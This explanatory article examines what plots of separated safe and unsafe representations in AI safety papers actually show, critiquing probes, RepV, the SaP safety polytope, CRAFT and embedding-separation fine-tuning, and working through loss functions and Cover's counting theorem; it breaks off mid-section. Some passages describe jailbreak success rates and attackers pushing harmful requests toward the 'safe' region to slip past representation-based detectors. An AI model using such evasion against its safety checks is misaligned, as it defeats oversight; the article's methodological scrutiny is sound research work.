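# What trained separability of safe and unsafe behavior does and does not show

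## What is claimed when safe and unsafe behavior is called separable

Two groups of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary can separate them, with all of one group on one side and all of the other group on the other. The boundary is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. Many machine learning classifiers work by looking for such a boundary. In AI safety research, the points represent texts, such as requests to a chatbot or plans for a robot, and the groups are the texts that somebody has labelled safe and those labelled unsafe.

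Several recent papers report that safe and unsafe texts separate in this sense, often showing a scatter plot with a line between two clusters of dots. Such a plot can have very different explanations. The model may represent safety, the clusters may differ in something else that correlates with the labels, or the method that produced the plot may have used the labels to separate the dots.

### Representations, probes and projections

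A language model turns a prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and each layer transforms the vectors from the layer before. The vector that stands for an input at a given layer is a *representation* of that input. Text encoders, which are models built to turn a passage into a vector, also produce representations, usually called embeddings.

Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to illustrate separability. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) contrasts the prompt "How do I build an explosive device at home?" with "How do I build a birdhouse at home?" Suppose a model represents the explosives prompt as (4, 1) and the birdhouse prompt as (1, 2), with other dangerous requests near the first point and other harmless ones near the second. The vertical line x = 2.5 then separates the two groups.

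A *probe* is a small classifier that learns such a boundary from labelled examples while the model's weights stay fixed. A linear probe gives each representation h the score w·h + b, a weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant, and classifies the input as unsafe when the score is above zero. With w = (1, 0) and b = −2.5, the explosives prompt scores 1.5 and the birdhouse prompt −1.5. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* uses a simpler method, subtracting the average safe representation from the average unsafe one. The difference, here (3, −1), is a direction that points from safe to unsafe, and a prompt's position along it can serve as its score.

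Some arrangements of safe and unsafe prompts can't be separated by a straight line. If two safe prompts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and two unsafe ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each group occupies one diagonal of a square, and no line separates them. But multiplying each prompt's two coordinates gives 1 for the safe prompts and −1 for the unsafe ones, so a boundary at 0 separates them. A *learned projection* is also a map into a new space, but a training procedure finds it using the labels. For example, *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) trained a small neural network to map text embeddings of robot and driving plans into a space where "safe" and "unsafe" plans fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary.

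If a flat boundary separates the data after a linear projection P, one already existed in the original space, because the score w·(Ph) + b equals (Pᵀw)·h + b. The projection only makes the separation easier to see. A nonlinear projection can create a flat boundary that did not exist in the original space, as the multiplication does.

### Found and trained separability

*Found separability* is separation in a representation that was not trained on the safety labels in question. *Trained separability* is separation in a space fitted to those labels. The two can look the same in a plot, but found separability is evidence about the model and its inputs, because the labels played no part in producing it. Trained separability also depends on the labels and on how flexible the projection was, and the plot does not show how much each factor contributed.

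Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, examined 11 language models on six scientific topics. High-level meaning occupied low-dimensional parts of the models' internal spaces, where flat boundaries could separate the topics. The separation was clearer in deeper layers, and also when the prompt called for structured reasoning or alignment behavior, even with the surface content unchanged. This is a fair example of found separability, though mostly of subject matter. They also trained a small nonlinear network on the final layer's vectors to detect malicious requests, and it substantially improved refusal rates. This is weaker evidence of linear separability in the original space, because a nonlinear classifier can work even if safe and malicious requests are not linearly separable there.

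Separability that is found rather than trained can also fail to appear, which is part of why it is informative. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports comparisons in language models ranging from clearly distinct domains to ambiguous ones, with separation degrading as the domains become more ambiguous. Safety labels are often closer to the ambiguous end. For example, whether a question about drug doses is harmful can depend on who asks it and why.

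In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) compared safe and unsafe prompts in four text encoders and four small generative language models. For their main English-language tests, they took 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts from each dataset or domain. At every layer, they computed the direction that best separates the two group averages relative to the spread within each group (linear discriminant analysis). They then used 100 more labelled prompts to measure each layer's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores above a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is chance). They trained a linear probe at the layer with the highest AUC.

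The results on the remaining prompts varied a good deal by subject. With the largest model, Llama-3.2-3B, a logistic regression probe reached an F1 score of 0.99 on finance, 0.80 on social media messaging and 0.75 on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech that is mostly implicit. (F1 combines missed unsafe prompts and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the best value.)

The models' weights never changed, so this counts as found separability, but the method used labels three times: to compute the directions, to choose the layer and to train the final probe. Choosing a layer by how far apart it holds safe and unsafe prompts already requires labels, so a caption in the paper is mistaken in calling the method "unsupervised". This choice does little to distort the result, because there were only between 13 and 29 layers to choose from, neighboring layers often scored within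 a point or two of the best, and the final scores come from prompts that played no part in the choice. Labels can influence the result far more when they are used to train a projector with many thousands of adjustable weights.

The "single direction" of the title is one direction per setting. Ermellino and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each domain and each language, on the grounds that safe and unsafe are not fixed universal categories. They report no test of one domain's direction on another domain, so their results support a much weaker claim than a single direction for safety in general.

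### Four readings of the same plot

How much a separation proves depends first on which data it appears in. A probe or projection learns from training data. Held-out data come from the same source but are withheld from training, and shifted data differ from the training data in some systematic way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

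In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. This is the same diagonal layout as the four prompts above, which a nonlinear network can separate. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same pattern, but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Testing on more held-out data from the same source would not have exposed this, however much was used.

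People use a plot of separated safe and unsafe points to support at least four claims, here in order of strength:

1. The projection fits these labels.
2. The input vectors carry information that predicts the labels on new examples.
3. That information is about safety, and not about something that travels with it.
4. The model represents safety and acts on it.

Evidence for one of these does not carry over to the next, so each needs its own test.

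Claim 1 is false if training examples lie on the wrong side of the boundary, which can be checked by counting them. With a flexible enough projection, the claim is rarely false. Model representations have so many dimensions that probes run a considerable risk of picking up spurious correlations, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns. Even a clean plot of training points supports only claim 1.

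Claim 2 is about the vectors and is tested on held-out data. It is false if no probe or projection can predict the labels of new examples better than a method that does not use the vectors, such as always guessing the more common label. One failed projection does not show that the claim is false, because another might succeed. For this reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call it a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is absent.

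High accuracy needs interpretation too. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks what a score of 87.8 should be compared with, and cites studies in which probes recovered significant information even from networks with random weights. In such cases claim 2 is still true, but the probe succeeds because of the input text and not because of anything the model learned. The held-out scores from Ermellino and colleagues support claim 2 strongly for finance and more modestly for hate speech.

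Claim 3 is false if the separation depends on some other property that correlates with the labels in the data, as location did with shape in the star and moon pictures. It can be tested on shifted data in which safety and the other property are no longer correlated. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates the failure in a controlled setting. The representation contained the feature for the main task but not the feature for the concept that the probe was supposed to detect. When the task and the concept were uncorrelated in the data, the probe's accuracy was about 50 percent, which correctly indicated that the representation lacked the concept. Its accuracy rose with the correlation, although the representation still lacked the concept.

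The layer-by-layer figures of Ermellino and colleagues may show the same problem. On education prompts, the encoder BERT had an AUC of 0.97 at both its input layer and its last layer. Because the separation is already present before the network has processed the words in context, it probably depends a lot on which words the prompts contain.

A property that correlates with safety can also be closely related to it. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, found that the tested activation scores detected broad risk but could not be used alone to judge context. That is roughly the difference between detecting that a prompt is about explosives and detecting that it asks for help making them. What the labels mean also matters. Yang and colleagues' system labels a plan "safe" when a language model's verdict on it agrees with that of a formal checking tool, so a plan that breaks the rule can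 be labeled safe. Claim 3 would then have to be about agreement between the model and the tool.

Claim 4 is false if the model's behavior does not depend on the information that the probe or projection picks out. A probe cannot show this dependence. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so it can succeed even if the model does not use the information. A representation may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues therefore list evaluating a model's alignment or safety from probing results as one inappropriate use of probing. Testing claim 4 requires changing the information inside the model and observing what the model then does. Even if the behavior stays the same, it may still depend on that information, because the model may also hold it in a second place.

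Ermellino and colleagues believe they have passed such a test. They took unsafe prompts that the probe had correctly flagged, subtracted from each prompt's vector x a multiple α of the probe's weight vector (scaled to length one), and fed the altered vector back into the same probe. At values of α below 4, the probe reclassified nearly all the prompts as safe, while subtracting random directions had almost no effect. They concluded that the direction is "causally implicated in the model's decision-making process".

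However, the flip follows from arithmetic. The probe's score was w·x + b, and after the subtraction it is w·x + b − α‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. That must fall below zero once α exceeds the distance between x and the boundary, whatever w represents. A random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions is almost perpendicular to w, so subtracting it barely changes the score. A probe for whether a prompt mentions birds would therefore have passed the same test. No model produced output from the altered vectors, and half of the models were text encoders, which do not answer prompts.

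## How a separating projection is trained

A projection starts with random weights, so its output is initially unrelated to safety. In each training step, a program runs a small batch of labelled examples through the projection, computes a number called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This step is repeated many times. The labels affect training only through the loss, so the loss formula determines what kind of separation training produces.

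### Losses built on boundaries and distances

Cross-entropy is the most widely used loss for training classifiers, and RepV uses it too. The projection P turns a representation h into a new vector z = P(h), and a linear layer gives z the score s = w·z + b. The logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability that the example is unsafe. With y = 1 for unsafe examples and y = 0 for safe ones, the loss is

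−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

An unsafe example with a score of −2 is on the wrong side of the boundary and has a loss of 2.13. With a score of 2 its loss is 0.13, and with a score of 5 it is less than 0.01. The loss therefore falls as an example moves to the correct side and away from the boundary, but by less and less. It has no term for the distance between examples, so two unsafe examples can be far apart without increasing it. A linear probe can be trained with the same formula, but that training can move only the boundary, while training a projection can also move the points.

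Metric learning uses distances between examples instead of a boundary. Its classic formula is the contrastive loss, which is calculated on pairs of examples. If d is the distance between two examples after the projection, the loss is d² for a pair with the same label and max(0, α − d²) for a pair with different labels, where α is a margin chosen in advance.

Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, applied this to an agent that learns by trial and error to cross a small grid without stepping into lava. They labeled a state unsafe if the agent was in lava or one action away from it. An encoder compressed the picture of the grid to 50 numbers, and the contrastive loss used a margin of 10. At a distance of 2, two states with the same label have a loss of 4, and two with different labels have a loss of 6. The loss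 for different labels falls to zero once the distance reaches √10, or about 3.2, while the loss for matching labels is zero only when the two points coincide. They also trained a decoder to rebuild the picture from the 50 numbers, which forces the encoder to keep information that it could discard under the contrastive loss alone.

While exploring, the agent measured the average distance from its current state to ten stored unsafe states, and checked its next action only if that distance was below 2.5. It learned to reach the goal, whereas an agent using an earlier method that checked actions in every state stayed near the start and received no reward. However, the new agent stepped into lava more often.

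The encoder was trained on only one of the three grid layouts. Doan and colleagues rightly attribute the clear separation in that layout to the training. The plots for the other two layouts are better evidence, since the encoder was not trained on their labels. Doan and colleagues judge that it generalized well enough to those layouts, but they give no error rate.

The contrastive loss applies one margin to all pairs, although some safe and unsafe examples differ much more than others. The triplet loss avoids this by comparing distances with each other. It takes an anchor example, a positive example with the same label and a negative example with the other label, and costs

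max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + m).

Suppose the anchor is the request for explosives, the positive is another dangerous request, and the negative is the birdhouse question. With a margin m of 0.1, if the anchor is 0.5 from the positive and 0.8 from the negative, the loss is zero, even though the two dangerous requests are still some way apart. If the negative is only 0.55 away, the loss is 0.05.

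Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, generalized the triplet loss to use every example in the batch at once. They scale each projected vector to length one, so that the product zᵢ·zₐ measures how similar two examples are. For an anchor i, the supervised contrastive loss is the average, over all examples p with the same label, of

−log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ],

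where the sum runs over all other examples a in the batch, whatever their label. The temperature τ is a small positive number that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar. Take a batch with one example of the anchor's own label at a similarity of 0.5 and one of the other label at 0.4. With τ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. If training moves the similarities to 0.9 and 0, the loss falls to about 0.0001. The adjustments are largest for hard cases, meaning examples of the same label that are still far apart and examples of different labels that are still close.

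On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the loss gave 81.4 percent accuracy, 0.8 points above the best cross-entropy result for the same network. A small change to the formula had a much larger effect. In a smaller network, taking the average inside the logarithm instead of outside it lowered accuracy from 78.7 to 67.4 percent.

Khosla and colleagues also discarded the projection after training. They fitted a linear classifier to the layer before it and reported its accuracy. The labels had shaped this layer too, but the loss directly forced the classes apart in the projected space, which they did not test. Papers on safe and unsafe text often present the projected space itself as the result.

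### How much the choice of loss matters

In the late 2010s, papers on metric learning often reported that new losses more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested 14 methods with the same image network, batch size and procedure for tuning each method's settings. They trained on half of the classes in each dataset and tested on the other half. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbor belonged to the same class, averaged over ten training runs.

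| Images | Before training on these labels | Weakest method | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1 | 63.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Cars | 46.9 | 78.5 | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Products | 50.7 | 71.0 | 73.1 | 76.2 |

Training on the labels added 12 to 39 points, while the choice of method changed the result by 5 to 7 points. The oldest loss function performed best on the bird dataset.

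The earlier papers had found larger gains for several reasons. Some gave the new method a stronger network than its competitors, and most tuned their settings on the test data. The old losses were also poorly implemented, for example with a triplet margin of 1 when about 0.1 works best, and later papers copied the low scores. Normalized mutual information, a popular measure of cluster quality, was also misleading. On the product images, networks with random weights scored between 73 and 81 out of 100 because the dataset has about 20,000 classes.

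These results are about image search, and a safety projection has only two classes, so the numbers do not carry over. But a gain over a baseline still means little unless the baseline had the same inputs and was trained with the same care. Most of these losses would also have pulled the groups apart, so a separated plot does not show that the loss used was better than the others.

### What RepV learns to separate

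Yang and colleagues built RepV to check whether a robot's plan follows a rule written in ordinary language. The language model GPT-4.1-mini writes each plan as a short Python program for a task such as turning left at an intersection. The programs call functions that set the robot's speed, stop it, or check whether a pedestrian is in view.

Each plan gets two verdicts on whether it complies with a rule. One comes from a second language model, o1-mini, which is given the plan and the rule and also produces a short rationale. The other, used as the reference answer, comes from a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever violate a logical formula. An algorithm converts the plan into a diagram of states and transitions for the checker, and each rule is written as a formula in temporal logic. For example, the formula for "yield to pedestrian" means that whenever there is a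 pedestrian, the robot must not issue a speed command at the next step.

The training label records whether the two verdicts agree:

| Model checker's verdict | o1-mini's verdict | RepV's label |
|---|---|---|
| obeys the rule | obeys the rule | safe |
| obeys the rule | breaks the rule | unsafe |
| breaks the rule | breaks the rule | safe |
| breaks the rule | obeys the rule | unsafe |

Yang and colleagues note that this use of "safe" differs from the everyday one. The two clusters in their plots are correct and incorrect verdicts by o1-mini, so dangerous and harmless plans can appear in either cluster.

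The text encoder text-embedding-3-small turns the plan and the rationale into 1,536 numbers. This input does not include the rule or the verdict, except as far as the rationale reveals them. Three fully connected layers, with 197,000 weights in total, map the 1,536 numbers to 10, and a linear classifier divides the 10-dimensional space into a safe and an unsafe side. RepV keeps o1-mini's verdict on a new plan if the plan lands on the safe side and reverses the verdict if it lands on the unsafe side.

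In one example, o1-mini judged that a plan for crossing an intersection broke the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians", with the explanation that it "partially meets the rule". The projection placed the plan at a distance of 1.25 from the center of the safe cluster and 1.10 from the center of the unsafe one. RepV therefore reversed the verdict, and the model checker confirmed that the plan complied. (RepV also converts such distances into a probability that the verdict is correct.)

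For training, Yang and colleagues generated 400 plans and paired each with one of 15 rules at random. They went through the plans 10 times in batches of 20, updating the weights 200 times in 144 milliseconds. There were nearly 500 adjustable weights for every label.

The 15 rules express only five logical formulas, each worded three ways. For example, "Let pedestrians pass first" and "Give the right of way to all pedestrians" express the same formula. The 15 driving rules set aside for testing are further wordings of the same five formulas, so an "unseen" driving rule is a new wording of a constraint the projection was already trained on.

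Yang and colleagues show the 10-dimensional space before training, with the two groups mixed, and after training, with a line between them. The "before" picture shows the output of an untrained projection, so readers can't use it to determine whether the groups were already separable in the 1,536 input numbers. They would need to know that to distinguish separability that was already there from separability that training produced.

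### How well RepV did, and against what

A better test is how the trained projection performs on new plans. Yang and colleagues tested it in four settings: the driving simulator where they had trained it, a wheeled robot with the same functions and tasks, a four-legged robot indoors, and a drone. In each setting, they checked 40 plans against each of 5 rules, for 200 judgments. RepV's final verdict matched the model checker's at least 95 percent of the time in the first two settings and at least 90 percent in the other two.

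The indoor robot and the drone are the harder test because their rules included constraints with no counterpart in training, such as limits on altitude and landing speed, and Yang and colleagues did not retrain the projection. A projection that had only memorized its 400 labels would not be expected to work there.

These accuracies also measure how well the projection tells "safe" from "unsafe", so 95 percent accuracy on compliance means the projection is right 95 percent of the time. RepV's final verdict is correct exactly when it keeps a correct verdict or reverses an incorrect one, and in both cases the projection has put the plan on the right side of the boundary.

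A program that ignores the vectors and labels every plan "safe" never reverses o1-mini's answer, so its accuracy equals o1-mini's own. If o1-mini were right 70 percent of the time, RepV's projection would have added a great deal. If it were right 93 percent of the time, the projection would have added little in the driving settings and lowered accuracy in any setting where RepV scored below that. Yang and colleagues do not report o1-mini's accuracy by itself, so their results do not establish that the vectors predict the labels better than always guessing the most common label would.

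The RepV paper compares its method with two others and reports gains of up to 15 percent. One of the two is GPT-4.1-nano, which judges compliance by step-by-step reasoning. RepV uses a different model, o1-mini, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate o1-mini is on its own.

The other was a neural network that predicted compliance, rather than agreement, from embeddings of the plans. Like RepV, it trained on 400 examples for 10 rounds, but it had ten layers instead of three and did not receive the rationales. As described, its input did not include the rule either. If so, it had to give the same answer for a plan under all five rules, even when the plan obeyed some and broke others. RepV's advantage over this baseline could easily be due to the extra text RepV received, so the comparison is weak evidence for the value of a separating projection.

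Yang and colleagues do not report two quick tests that would have helped. They could have trained a plain linear classifier on the same embeddings of plan and rationale. If it had matched RepV on new plans, the separation would have existed before the projection. They could also have trained the projection on shuffled labels, to see how clean the plot of training plans looks when the labels are unrelated to the plans.

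RepV attributes its good results on other robots to the space mainly capturing "the interpreter's reasoning behavior rather than domain-specific information". This is plausible, because the same interpreter, o1-mini, wrote the rationales in every setting. Its wrong verdicts may come with a recognizable kind of explanation, perhaps a hedged one like "partially meets the rule". RepV could then be useful for detecting one language model's errors even if its projection contains no information about robot safety.

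### Several boundaries in place of one

A single flat boundary suits a property that varies along one direction, but a text can be unsafe for unrelated reasons. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) therefore trains a set of boundaries that together enclose a safe region, called a polytope. The method, SaP (Safety Polytope), passes a language model's internal vector for a text through one trained layer, the concept encoder, to get a vector f. The text counts as safe only if φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for every constraint k, where the direction φₖ and the threshold ξₖ are learned.

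No single line could separate the four earlier prompts on the corners of a square into safe and unsafe, but the two constraints x − y ≤ 1 and y − x ≤ 1 do. The safe prompts, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), satisfy both constraints, and each unsafe prompt breaks one of them.

The loss penalizes a safe text for every constraint that it does not satisfy by a margin κ, so the text contributes the sum over k of max(0, κ + φₖ·f − ξₖ). An unsafe text has to break only one constraint, which an assignment rule j picks for it, so it contributes max(0, κ − φⱼ·f + ξⱼ). Further terms keep the weights small and most entries of f near zero. The language model's own weights stay fixed, as *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), a follow-up to SaP, also stresses.

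Chen and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that RepV lacks. They trained an ordinary neural network with the same number of weights on the same task, and it classified test examples more accurately than the polytope in all three language models (97.3 against 91.2 percent in Llama2-7B, 92.9 against 90.8 in Ministral-8B, and 87.6 against 84.0 in Qwen2-1.5B). The polytope is therefore not needed to tell the two groups apart. Much of its accuracy also does not depend on many constraints. In a separate test on labelled question-and-answer data, going from 1 constraint to 40 raised accuracy with Ministral-8B from 76.8 to 82.5 percent. Many of the constraints were rarely active in training.

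The main argument for the polytope is that it can be used to steer the language model. As the model writes, SaP checks the vector at each step and moves it back inside the safe region if it has left. Across nine methods of tricking a model into harmful answers, this cut the average success rate from 12.9 to 0.3 percent in Llama2-7B, from 55.8 to 3.3 percent in Ministral-8B and from 27.6 to 11.8 percent in Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed. Steering with the ordinary network worked less well, although it classified better. However, Chen and colleagues observed that SaP can make the output incoherent under many attacks, especially in Ministral-8B, so some of the drop in attack success may be due to garbled text.

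Individual constraints also specialized. One responded most to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. This is more informative than the overall separation, because the training labels were only "safe" or "unsafe" and the loss did not specify these categories.

### Retraining the model itself

RepV and SaP fit a map to vectors from a fixed model. Other methods change the model itself so that its vectors separate, which affects what a plot of them can show.

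The most direct method is Embedding Space Separation, introduced by Zhao, Wang and Shen (2026) in *Enhancing Safety of Large Language Models via Embedding Space Separation*. It builds on evidence that harmful and safe requests are typically linearly separable in language models, and that attackers exploit this by pushing the vector of a harmful request toward the safe side. The method fine-tunes the model to increase the distance between the two groups, while a second loss term penalizes departures from the model's original predictions on harmless inputs. The paper reports substantially better safety on several open models, with general abilities comparable to before. Some separation existed before this fine-tuning, but the added distance is a direct result of the training objective.

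*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CRAFT, a method that combines a trained projection with retraining. It is meant for models that write out their reasoning before they answer and that sometimes produce harmful reasoning followed by a harmless refusal. The projection maps the model's internal vector at the end of the reasoning to a vector z of length one. It is trained on pieces of reasoning labeled "safe", "unsafe" or "rethink", the last for cases that need reconsideration. A variant of the triplet loss, max(0, η − z·μ_safe + z·μ_unsafe), compares z with the centers of the safe and unsafe groups, μ_safe and μ_unsafe. The full objective adds a term that draws reasoning toward the "rethink" center.

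The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward depends on how close the projected reasoning is to the safe center, another on whether an outside evaluator considers the final answer safe, and a third on whether those two assessments agree. The model thus learns to produce reasoning that the projection places in the safe region.

On two sets of harmful requests, this reduced the average harmfulness score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 0.524 to 0.099, counting both reasoning and answers. The score fell only to 0.353 without the reward for closeness to the safe center, and to 0.423 without the contrastive stage and the two rewards that depend on it. Because the scores are based on the model's text and are independent of the projection, they show that the projection's space was useful as a training signal. Luo and colleagues also show clearer separation in the retrained model's vectors, but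 this is weaker evidence because training rewarded it.

The arrangement that training imposes can also differ from the one already in the model. CRAFT treats "rethink" as a middle stage between unsafe and safe, but before retraining, the average "safe" vector was closer to the average "unsafe" vector than to the average "rethink" vector in three of the four models measured. The "rethink" group does fall between the other two along the line that joins them, but it lies well off to the side of that line.

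Ordinary safety training also moves safe and harmful prompts apart inside a model, even when that isn't its aim. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, argue that common methods of training models on human preferences in effect estimate how far the distribution of preferred responses is from that of harmful ones. They use this to explain the separation. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) compares an unaligned version of Qwen-7B with several aligned versions. Every aligned version separated safe and harmful prompts more than the unaligned one did, by an amount that depended on the training method. The separation also seems to depend on language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* links models' failure to refuse harmful requests in less widely used languages to weaker separation in those languages.

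Separation in a finished chatbot can therefore count as found relative to a researcher's own labels, even if much of it comes from similar labels the developer used earlier. Measuring separation on the same prompts in the model before alignment shows how much.

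## How much separation meaningless labels would give

If a coin toss decided whether each text was labeled "safe" or "unsafe", the labels would be unrelated to the texts, so any separation would come from chance and the flexibility of the method. For flat boundaries, an exact formula gives the probability of such a separation from the number of examples and dimensions.

### Counting the labellings that a flat boundary can separate

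There are 2^N ways to give N points one of two labels each. The four corners of a square, for example, have 16 labellings, and a straight line can separate the two labels in 14 of them, counting the two in which all corners get the same label. It fails only when each label occupies one diagonal, as in the earlier example of four safe and unsafe prompts.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, proved a general formula for this count, which is now usually called Cover's function-counting theorem after a 1965 journal version. (The underlying geometry is older. Cover and Efron trace it to a proof by Steiner in 1826 for two and three dimensions.) The formula is for homogeneous boundaries, which pass through the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero. If N points are in general position in D dimensions, the number of labellings that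 such a boundary can separate is

C(N, D) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), summed from k = 0 to k = D − 1,

where "N − 1 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of N − 1.

Points in D dimensions are in general position when every set of D or fewer of them is linearly independent, meaning no point in the set is a sum of multiples of the others. In three dimensions, this means no three points lie in one plane through the origin. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, are in general position with probability one.

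Most classifiers use a boundary with an offset, the constant b in the score w·h + b. Appending a 1 to every point and b to w gives the same score, since (w, b)·(h, 1) = w·h + b, so a boundary with an offset in d dimensions is a homogeneous boundary in d + 1 dimensions. The square has two dimensions, so D is 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. If a boundary that separates a labelling of the first N points can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny tilt puts that point on either side, so the old labelling gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, D − 1) of the old labellings give two. Therefore C(N + 1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D − 1), and repeating this step from a single point, which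 has two labellings, gives the formula.

Dividing the count by 2^N gives the probability that a flat boundary can separate random labels. This equals the probability of getting at most D − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 when there are at least as many dimensions as points, and exactly one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, note that the probability falls very abruptly when D is large, from nearly 1 for somewhat fewer than 2D points to nearly 0 for somewhat more.

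### The calculation for RepV

RepV's text encoder represents each of the 400 training plans as 1,536 numbers, which RepV's projection reduces to 10. The table gives the probability that a flat boundary with an offset can separate 400 points whose labels were assigned by coin toss.

| Dimensions | Probability that random labels are separable |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹⁶ |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ |
| 50 | about 10⁻⁵⁶ |
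| 199 | exactly 1/2 |
| 250 | more than 0.999999 |
| 399 or more | 1 |

Even before any training, if the 400 embeddings are in general position in the original 1,536 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate each of their 2^400 (about 2.6 × 10^120) possible labellings. In 10 dimensions, the chance that a flat boundary can separate a random labelling is the same as the chance of getting at most 10 heads in 399 tosses of a fair coin.

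The second number applies only to points whose positions were settled before anyone drew the labels. RepV's training used the labels to choose the positions, and other labels would have led to other positions, so the number can't be used to rule out chance as an explanation for RepV's clean 10-dimensional plot.

Every labelling has a projection that separates it in 10 dimensions. If w separates the labelling in the original space, the projection can output w·h as its first coordinate and anything as the other nine. A boundary on the first coordinate then separates the groups. Whether meaningless labels can be separated therefore depends on the 1,536 input dimensions, not the 10 output dimensions. The figure of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ would be relevant if the projection had been fixed first, for example by training it on different plans.

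A nonlinear projection can have even more freedom to fit arbitrary labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For 400 plans and 1,536 dimensions, that is 2,336 weights. RepV's projection has 197,000, although they are arranged differently from those in the proof.

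### One direction that puts each group on a single point

With this many dimensions, even random labels can allow a direction w along which all the plans labeled unsafe land on one point and all the plans labeled safe land on another. It is enough to find w and b such that w·h + b equals 1 for every plan labeled unsafe and −1 for every plan labeled safe. This gives 400 linear equations, one per plan, with 1,537 unknowns (the 1,536 entries of w and the offset b). If the plans are in general position, the equations have infinitely many solutions whatever the labels are.

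Statisticians call this complete data piling. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, give its condition as d ≥ n − 1, so 399 dimensions are enough for 400 points. The piling direction that puts the two piles farthest apart is called the maximal data piling direction. Ahn and Marron (2010) named it in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination* and studied how well it classifies. Its formula multiplies the difference between the two group averages by a generalized inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together.

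The piles can be far apart even when the data is pure noise. Suppose each point's 1,536 numbers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and 400 points are split at random, half to each label. Along the maximal direction, the piles are then about 3.4 standard deviations apart. But new points from the same noise scatter around the midpoint between the piles with a standard deviation of 1, and about half land on the wrong side.

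In few dimensions, the maximal direction is the same as the one found by linear discriminant analysis, which Ermellino and colleagues used to compare layers. Their largest model, Llama-3.2-3B, has 3,072 numbers per layer, several times their number of prompts, so it was essential that they scored the directions on separate prompts.

A direction along which training points pile into two tight clusters may predict the classes of new points well or be useless for prediction. *Double data piling* describes high-dimensional settings in which independent test points also gather at separate places for each class.

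### Why the plot before training can look mixed

In a caption, Yang and colleagues describe the safe and unsafe plans as "inseparable" before training. If the 1,536-dimensional embeddings are in general position, they are separable, so the description can be true only of the untrained projection's output.

A two-dimensional plot leaves out almost all of the original dimensions. By Cover's formula, a line can separate the two classes in only 159,602 of the 2.6 × 10^120 ways to give 400 points in a plane one of two labels. So if someone chooses the two plotted dimensions without using the labels, randomly labelled points will practically always look mixed, even though a boundary in the full space separates them perfectly.

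Meaningful labels can also look mixed because many plots use principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions in which the points are most spread out. If safe and unsafe texts form two parallel rows, each ten units long and one unit apart, PCA's first direction runs along the rows, and projecting onto it mixes the two groups completely. *So you think you can PLS-DA?* (Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues, 2020) shows an artificial data set of this sort, in which PCA's first direction is the least helpful one for separating the labels.

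We should therefore expect the plot to be mixed before training and separated afterward, whether the labels are real or meaningless. The contrast shows that training changed the projection, but not that the projection captures a meaningful difference between the plans.

### Neural networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested whether networks would learn meaningless labels. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and replaced all the labels with random ones. They trained standard image networks on the relabeled photographs without changing any settings. The table compares the results with those from training on the true labels, in both cases without the usual measures against overfitting. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

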